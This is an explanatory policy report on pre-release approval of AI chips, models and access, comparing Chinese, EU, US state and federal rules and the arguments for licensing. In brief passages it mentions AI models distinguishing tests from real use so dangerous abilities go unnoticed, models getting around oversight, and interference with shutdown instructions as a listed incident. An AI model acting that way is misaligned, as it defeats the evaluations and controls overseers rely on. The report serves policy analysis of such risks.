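# Pre-clearance for access to computing power and AI models, and whether it stops unsafe deployments

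## What pre-clearance is and how to judge whether it works

Pre-clearance is a rule or practice that requires approval from an authority or supplier before an activity begins. Governments have long applied it to new medicines and aircraft. In artificial intelligence (AI), it now extends to the chips and computing power that AI runs on, the release of new models, and the use of models with restricted access. The question is whether these arrangements stop unsafe uses of AI or only record promises.

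A reviewer can rarely see everything that matters, so a clearance usually depends on assurances, which are promises or statements of fact. An applicant might say, for example, that the chips will stay in the named building, that the developer has tested whether the model can help people make weapons, or that the customer is a hospital and not a front company. Some assurances are false when they are given, and others become outdated when the model, the user or the building changes.

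In its strictest form, pre-clearance makes an activity illegal without a government licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a regime for AI, which it calls "approval regulation". Under it, a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The proposal is modelled on aircraft certification. A manufacturer brings a new design to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the two agree on a set of ground and flight tests that would show the plane is airworthy, and the agency approves the design only after verifying the results. For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees toxicity studies and then trials on thousands of patients, after which its review team has 6 to 10 months to decide.

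Many pre-clearance schemes are looser than that. A scheme's label is a poor guide to how strict it is, which depends on whether a developer who is refused can go ahead anyway. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, invites US developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) and the Center for American Progress both describe the result as licensing in all but name.

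### Before the harm and after it

Most other ways of controlling a dangerous product act after its release. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, and a recall takes the product back. AI law so far relies on such measures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) calls them the dominant blueprint and cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to monitor high-risk systems on the market and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting critical incidents, and imposes civil penalties, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. A developer can comply with all of these requirements without asking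 permission to release a model.

The case that led to pre-clearance in American drug law shows that people can die when a product is tested only after it is sold. In 1937, *Certified Safe* recounts, the S.E. Massengill company sent out 633 crates of a new liquid form of a common strep medicine. Reports of deaths arrived about a month later. A laboratory of the American Medical Association then ran the first toxicity test on the liquid and found diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered all 234 gallons that remained, but by then more than 100 people had died. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety before sale.

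Massengill's own control laboratory had cleared the medicine before it shipped, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Defenders of pre-clearance should find this uncomfortable, because the medicine passed a review that didn't check whether it was poisonous.

Recall is an even weaker remedy for some AI models. A developer who publishes a model for download cannot retrieve the copies, and there is no physical stock to count.

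Liability has a different weakness, which Steven Shavell, an economist of law, set out formally. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a party spends an amount x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A party who faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something else:

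x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that anyone sues and y is what the party owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $2 billion could cause $10 billion of harm, and that victims would sue half the time. The company will take as much care as if the harm were $1 billion.

A rule that everyone must satisfy before starting does not depend on q or y. But the regulator in Shavell's model knows the spread of risks but not each party's own risk, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Parties safer than average then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little. The model favours combining the rule with liability in most cases where lawsuits give too little incentive for care, though liability adds nothing to the rule where that incentive is very weak. A later article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), adds administrative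 costs to the factors that decide the choice between them.

But the 1983 model assumes that every party meets the standard, so nobody fakes a test result or moves the work abroad. That simplification is fair for comparing two legal tools, but anyone judging pre-clearance for AI needs to know whether parties would comply.

### Where a gate can stand

Developers train AI models by running enormous amounts of computation on specialised chips in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that largely determine what it produces from a given input. When training ends, the weights amount to a single computer file, and anyone who has that file has the model. People can also use models and chips remotely, by sending requests over the internet to a machine that somebody else controls. Whoever controls the machine can monitor the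 traffic and cut it off. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider may be in a different country from the hardware.

"Frontier model" is a looser term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which works in conversation but is too vague for a statute. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used in later modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. The 2026 executive order instead relies on a classified test of a model's cyber abilities and a decision by the director of the National Security Agency, so a model can meet one definition without meeting the other.

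The earliest point at which pre-clearance can apply is the sale of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons for controlling access there: chips are physical, so a seller can withhold them; regulators can measure computing power; and a handful of companies dominate key steps of production. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people. Rented computing power belongs at the same stage, with a cloud provider doing the checks instead of a customs officer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers can keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules, and that this allows finer control than a ban on exporting hardware. Unlike the seller of a chip, a cloud provider can still cut off a customer's access after the deal is made.

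Pre-clearance can also apply to the release of a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes a licence that a developer would need before deploying a new frontier model widely, but cautions that this may be too late, because a thief could steal the weights or an insider could leak them before release. Some proposals therefore apply pre-clearance to training instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual approach in which companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches.

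The last stage of pre-clearance controls who can use a finished model. A developer can do this alone by deciding which customers may use a restricted model. Governments have begun to do so too. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

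Clearance at one of these gates does not carry over to the next. Approving a shipment of chips does not establish that what runs on them is safe. The official who reviews the sale can ask about the buyer, the destination and the stated purpose, but the owner can then load other models onto the chips, including ones that nobody had begun to train when the licence was granted. People can easily forget this when a government announces that it has "cleared" a large AI data centre.

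### Catching and stopping

A reviewer can detect that a deployment is unsafe without preventing it, if the law gives no power to refuse or the applicant finds a way round the refusal. Thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, is a mild example. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, famously rejected the application to sell it in the United States, but it still caused 17 abnormal births there.

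Reviewers also make mistakes, either approving something unsafe (a false clearance) or blocking or delaying something safe (a false refusal). The harm from a false refusal is harder to see because it consists of lost benefits, which incident reports don't record. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives examples of these benefits for models whose weights anyone may download: security teams could inspect and adapt such a model on their own machines, hospitals or firms could keep sensitive data on their premises, and speakers of less common languages could get versions that large developers might not make.

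A simple formula helps to keep the parts of the problem separate. It is an illustration and does not come from data:

share of unsafe deployments prevented = c × d × e

The letter c stands for the share of unsafe deployments that go through review, d for the share of those that the review catches, and e for the share of the resulting refusals that actually prevent deployment. Even if c = 0.7, d = 0.8 and e = 0.9, their product is about 0.50, so about half of unsafe deployments still go ahead.

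Better testing alone can raise the share only to 0.63, even with a perfect test (d = 1), because 30% of unsafe deployments are never tested and a tenth of refusals fail to stop the deployment. The legal definition of what needs clearance therefore matters as much as the quality of the tests. If a licensing law borrowed California's threshold, a developer who built a model with dangerous abilities using fewer than 10^26 operations would not need clearance, and c would drop.

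The three numbers also affect each other. If a tougher review raises d from 0.8 to 0.95 but drives more developers to release from places where the rule does not apply, so that c falls from 0.7 to 0.55, the share prevented falls to 0.47. The regulator's own statistics still improve, because they cover only the people who applied.

The formula treats all unsafe deployments as equally bad, though the people who avoid pre-clearance may well be the most dangerous. It also leaves out faults that developers fix before applying because they expect a review. The product could therefore overstate or understate how well pre-clearance works, and real values for c, d and e are hard to find. Even d, which looks the easiest to measure, is in doubt. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

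### When most applicants are harmless

The number of safe applicants a gate turns away depends heavily on how rare the unsafe ones are. In a pool of 100 applications, for example, 5 might be unsafe, and a test might catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones.

| | Refused | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

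The test blocks 4 unsafe applications and about 9.5 safe ones, and lets 1 unsafe one through. Around 70% of the refusals are therefore wrong. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate, and *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) pairs it with the false omission rate, which here is the share of cleared applications that are unsafe. That share is 1 in 86.5, or a little over 1%. Although both rates describe the same test, an applicant will conclude from the first that the regulator is reckless with other people's work, while the regulator can cite the second to claim that nearly everything it approves is safe.

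If 1 application in 100 were unsafe instead of 5, about 93% of refusals would be wrong. If 30 in 100 were unsafe, about 23% would be wrong. A regulator can change these percentages without changing the test by narrowing who has to apply, but some unsafe applicants may then be exempt.

The table and the formula give the same result. If the 5 unsafe applications are 70% of all unsafe deployments, there are about 7.1 in total, and the reviewer never sees about 2.1 of them. The reviewer wrongly clears 1 of the 5 and refuses the other 4. Of those refusals, 3.6 hold, so pre-clearance prevents 3.6 of the 7.1 unsafe deployments, or about half, as before. The reviewer also refuses 9.5 safe applications.

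Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the unsafe deployments would do and on how "unsafe" is defined. Aviation uses an accepted failure rate of 10^-9. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and that some uses, such as emergency response, have no accident record from which to derive one. Until a rate is set, a regulator and a developer can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which row an application belongs in.

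## Approval, filing and disclosure: what different laws demand before release

Many governments now require AI developers to take some step before they release a model, but few of these governments can stop the release. A filing requirement may or may not give them that power. In China, a company that files its chatbot may be refused. Under a bill in the US Congress, a company would file a statement of its owners and addresses, and the official who received it could not reject it on the grounds that the model was unsafe.

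China's internet regulator can block a release. In the European Union, an outside body can block the release of a few kinds of product, but nobody can block the release of the models those products are built on. The three American states with frontier AI laws require disclosure but cannot block a release.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials apply this requirement to most public chatbots.

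The CAC requires companies to complete a separate procedure for generative AI before launch. This is stricter than the older rule on recommendation algorithms that Article 17 relies on, which gives a company ten working days after launch to file.

The company first tests its own model and writes up the results. It sends them to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its list of blocked keywords, its rules for the workers who label training data, and a set of test questions. Provincial officials examine the documents and try out the model, then pass the application to Beijing. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the company must display. A product that only calls a model someone else has already filed can go through a shorter local registration.

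TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, sets the pass marks. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The developer must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The developer must also put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a list it ought to answer. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

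The limit on refusing harmless questions is unusual because a model can fail for being too cautious. The other pass marks are less demanding than they look, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so a pass is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

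The CAC had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, 346 by March 2025 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It publishes only the services that passed, so outsiders cannot tell how many unsafe services the review catches or how many safe ones it blocks.

Officials can order an unfiled service to suspend operations and can have a foreign one blocked. App stores add a second barrier. Two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store.

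### India's two-week approval rule

India tried something similar in March 2024 and gave it up almost at once. In an advisory on 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was still under test or unreliable. Platforms had 15 days to report on their compliance. The advisory did not explain how to apply, which tests a model had to pass or how long a decision would take.

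Start-up founders objected, and the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement but kept an instruction to label the output of untested models as possibly unreliable. The original rule lasted only two weeks, too short a time to show whether it would have stopped any unsafe deployments. Its withdrawal does show how hard it is to defend an approval requirement when nobody has decided what the approver will check.

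### The European Union: certificates for some products, notification for models

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for AI products with sensitive uses and another for general-purpose models. Only the product rules require anything like approval.

"High-risk" systems include those that sort job applicants, score people's credit or serve as a safety part in a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which means checking and documenting that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself and doesn't need an official's approval. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the system in an EU database.

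Some biometric systems need outside review unless the provider has followed official standards. AI in products that already needed outside review, such as many medical devices, needs it too. The reviewer is a "notified body", a testing organisation designated by a government. It can refuse to issue a certificate, and the provider cannot lawfully sell the product without one. This is pre-clearance, but it covers a small part of the market and does not cover frontier models as such.

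The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these rules for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay the rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

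The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

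The Commission may therefore hear about a model while it is still in training, but the Act gives it no procedure for approving the release. After release, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has had these powers since August 2026.

Those powers work only if the Commission learns what has gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents that came to light in 2026. One involved RubyGems, which hosts software packages, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the second. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the scope of the reporting duty depends on a single definition.

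### California, New York and Illinois: publish, then release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified version. The report gives basic information such as the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a framework for managing these risks. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework includes security for unreleased model weights, incident response, and risks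 from the company's own internal use of a model, such as the model getting around oversight.

The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars retaliation against staff who report such risks, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

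Under SB 53, a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. For example, if the framework rules out releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, releasing one would be illegal. The law can thus amount to a ban on certain unsafe releases, but the developer decides what to prohibit, runs the test and judges the result. It can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes its reasons.

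*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), defends this division of labour. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence for better rules later, since acting too early could entrench bad ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

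That is a reasonable case for SB 53 as a way to learn about risk, but a weaker one for it as a way to stop a dangerous release, because the government may receive the evidence on the day the model is released to the public. Ziosi et al. concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

The computing threshold also leaves a gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it would not cover the models the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released by then, although tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. From 2027, a state agency must report each year on whether the definitions need to change.

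New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, was stricter than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Even the original would not have been pre-clearance, because no official would have reviewed the model before release. A court would have decided afterwards whether the risk had been unreasonable.

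According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the act still requires developers to publish a transparency report before release, with much the same contents as California's. On its reading, regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks. The act is more prescriptive about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act, and fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

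Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, and that the law also requires public transparency reports for new frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum fines match New York's and that only the state Attorney General can enforce the law.

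Illinois adds an annual audit, in which an independent third party checks whether the developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York do not require an outside check. But the Illinois auditor does not clear each model, so a developer can release one without waiting for the auditor's opinion. Disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

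Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found that New York had harmonised its law with California's instead of adding to a patchwork. For duties before release, the national-standard view is more accurate, because in all three states a developer that publishes an honest report of alarming test results has met its disclosure duty and can release the model unless its own framework rules that out.

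### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has considered several frontier AI proposals this year. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. ArcaMax reported that it appeared days after President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. The main dispute was over state laws, which the draft would preempt for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

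Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the three-year bar covered only state laws on model development. It was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop in July 2025. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

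On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

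Under one clause, which resembles a licence requirement, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no information about its models. The penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

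The developer must publish a transparency report on the model before or at release, much as in California. Very large developers must also hire an "independent verification organization" to assess at least every six months whether their precautions are adequate. The government licenses these organisations, but not the models they assess. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but cannot stop a release.

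Section 8 allows the Secretary to issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill lets the Secretary block a model before release, because an order can apply to a model still in development. But the burden of proof is the reverse of the one in drug licensing. Under section 8, a developer can go ahead unless the Secretary acts, and if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary also has to know about the danger in time. Large developers would send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models about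 every three months, which might give some warning, but the report on a new model could arrive only when the model is released.

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from setting up their own frontier licences. Section 9 bars them from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including any requirement related to catastrophic risk to obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model. Unlike the bar in the June draft, this one has no end date.

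Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year.

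The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, allowing the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. Incidents include loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. The bill does not require anyone's approval before release, and the switch would not work on downloaded copies.

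These measures use different criteria to decide whom they cover, including computing operations, revenue, spending and the price of computing power. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules, warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

Neither bill has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in early September. Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

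| Regime | Trigger | Duty before release | Power to refuse | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Self-testing, then provincial and national review | Yes | Suspension of the service; penalties under other laws |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed sensitive use, or safety part of a regulated product | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider itself | Only where an outside body must certify | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
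| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; evaluate and document the model | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model later | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a transparency report; large developers also need a framework | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
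| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from 2027) | Frontier models; most duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a transparency report; the yearly audit is not tied to release | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| India, advisory of 1 March 2024 (withdrawn) | Untested or unreliable model offered to Indian users | Get government permission | Yes, for two weeks | General penalties under information technology law |
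| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations; tiers by revenue and spending | Publish a report; large developers also file an ownership statement | Only by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | More than $100 million of computing power and at least $500 million revenue | No approval or filing; the company must be able to shut the system down | No; orders follow an incident | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order |

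## The argument for licensing AI models before release, and the objections

Few of the laws in force let an official refuse a release, and supporters of licensing want to change that. Their argument has five premises:

1. Irreversibility: nobody can undo some of the harms that follow a release, above all when the developer has published the weights.
2. Recognition: a reviewer can recognise the danger before release.
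3. Competence: a regulator can judge the danger well, fairly and in time.
4. Coverage: the rule applies to the developers who matter.
5. Cost: the harm avoided exceeds the cost of delays and false refusals.

Supporters conclude that developers of the most capable models should need a licence to release them. That conclusion follows only if licensing is better than the alternatives, since a lighter rule might prevent as much harm with fewer drawbacks.

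The recognition, competence and coverage premises are empirical, and evidence about tests, regulators and evasion could refute them. Irreversibility is close to a fact for published weights, but for a model that stays on the developer's servers, it depends on how soon somebody notices the harm. The cost premise is only partly empirical. Evidence can show how long reviews take and how often they go wrong, but not how much benefit is worth giving up to prevent an attack.

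### From a white paper to draft bills

The argument for licensing took its present form in 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release; developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely available model; and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. Rules for particular users, such as hospitals or power companies, would not cover criminals.

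The paper limits licensing to the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justifies.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, the law blog Inside Privacy reported. The first of its five pillars was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies would have needed a licence to develop "sophisticated general-purpose AI models (e.g., GPT-4)", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which supported the idea. GPT-4 was already on the market, so the senators wanted to license the kind of model for which the white paper had described licensing as premature.

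The same two senators introduced a bill in September 2025. It would require developers to join a federal evaluation programme before their models entered interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The tests would cover use as a weapon and loss of control, MacKenzie explained in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

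Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that governments should have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research. Anthropic would itself be subject to this power. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company no longer thinks disclosure is enough, because one of its models had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The newest proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (4 December 2026), would require independent testing before deployment and ban the most dangerous systems.

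Legislatures have so far preferred milder measures than licensing. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

### Harm that nobody can undo

One hard case tests every premise of the argument for licensing. A developer applies to publish the weights of a model that, in the reviewer's tests, cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus. Someone downloads the model and spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning it (training it further on a small, specialised dataset), after which it can help make the virus.

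*Frontier AI Regulation* recounts that in March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model to imitate ChatGPT. Later research found that models fine-tuned this way did not match the abilities of the larger models they imitated. The experiment therefore shows that modifying a model can be cheap, but not that $600 can add a dangerous ability to a model that lacks it.

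LLaMA also shows how little control a developer keeps over weights it has shared. Meta offered them only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. If the same happened in the hard case, withdrawing the licence would achieve nothing.

The argument that release is irreversible is weaker for hosted models, which stay on the developer's servers, because the developer controls who may fine-tune them and can withdraw them within hours. Some harms would still be permanent, since a user who has obtained a recipe for a virus keeps it. But irreversibility is a much stronger reason to require a licence for publishing weights than for opening a chatbot to the public, so a single rule for both would be hard to justify.

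### Seeing the danger in advance

How a reviewer could catch a model that becomes dangerous after fine-tuning depends on where the dangerous ability comes from. If the model already has the knowledge but has been trained to refuse, the reviewer can ask for a version without the refusals, a kind of access that Anthropic's framework anticipates. If the fine-tuning adds the knowledge, the reviewer has to guess what data other people will use.

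A regulator could give its testers a budget, say $100,000, let them modify the model as an attacker would, and refuse the licence if they succeed. This would catch a $600 modification if the testers thought of it, but not a technique that somebody invents a year later. Users have found such techniques before, such as telling a model to reason step by step, which improves its answers.

*Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a middle category for models that show no severe risk in testing but about which notable doubt remains. The developer would keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new techniques for perhaps 12 months. This is sensible, but it only works while the developer still controls the weights. In the hard case, this means refusing publication of the weights for a year while allowing hosted use.

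The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making the best objection to the premise that reviewers can recognise a dangerous model before release. He said "You have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. If he is right, a review before release will miss some of those capabilities. Amodei now wants governments to be able to block releases, which is compatible with his objection if licences are granted in stages, as with drug trials, and each wider release depends on the results of the narrower one.

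Gradual misuse is harder to deal with. A model that writes persuasive text is equally useful to an advertiser and a propagandist, and no test of the model can show which of them will use it. A million small frauds might do more damage than one spectacular attack, without any of them seeming like a reason to refuse a licence. Most supporters respond by narrowing the aim of licensing. Anthropic's four categories leave out everyday fraud and propaganda, which other laws would have to handle. That preserves the premise, but it means a licence doesn't show that a model is safe in the ordinary sense.

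### A competent and impartial regulator

The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. In mid-2026, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI had a budget of $15 million and needed $84 million a year for its part in the government's AI plan. That plan did not include a licensing system, which would presumably cost more. Money looks easier to find than experts, since $84 million is about 8% of the $1 billion in yearly research spending that Anthropic's framework uses to identify a large developer. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

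A regulator without its own experts will borrow the companies' experts, and may come to see the risks as the companies do. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this concern about OpenAI's rival plan for federal oversight, under which CAISI would develop missing test methods with the companies it evaluates. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends independent advice, staff rotation, and waiting periods before regulators take jobs in the industry. The small number of applicants may help more, since the Institute counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for one government team to test their models itself.

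A separate difficulty is that the agency may not finish its reviews on time. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an overworked agency would let models through without examining them. If the law instead made developers wait, the same agency would hold back safe models. Neither rule would speed up the reviews.

Even a competent agency could show favouritism. An official with the power to refuse a release could use it to delay a company that has annoyed the government, or approve one that has pleased it. The concern is plausible, since the US administration negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic over individual models in 2026. Anthropic's framework includes several safeguards, such as equal standards for equally capable models and quick review by a court. Another option would let the agency act only on listed violations, rather than on its own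 view of the risk. These violations could include a missing report or an evaluator's finding that a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

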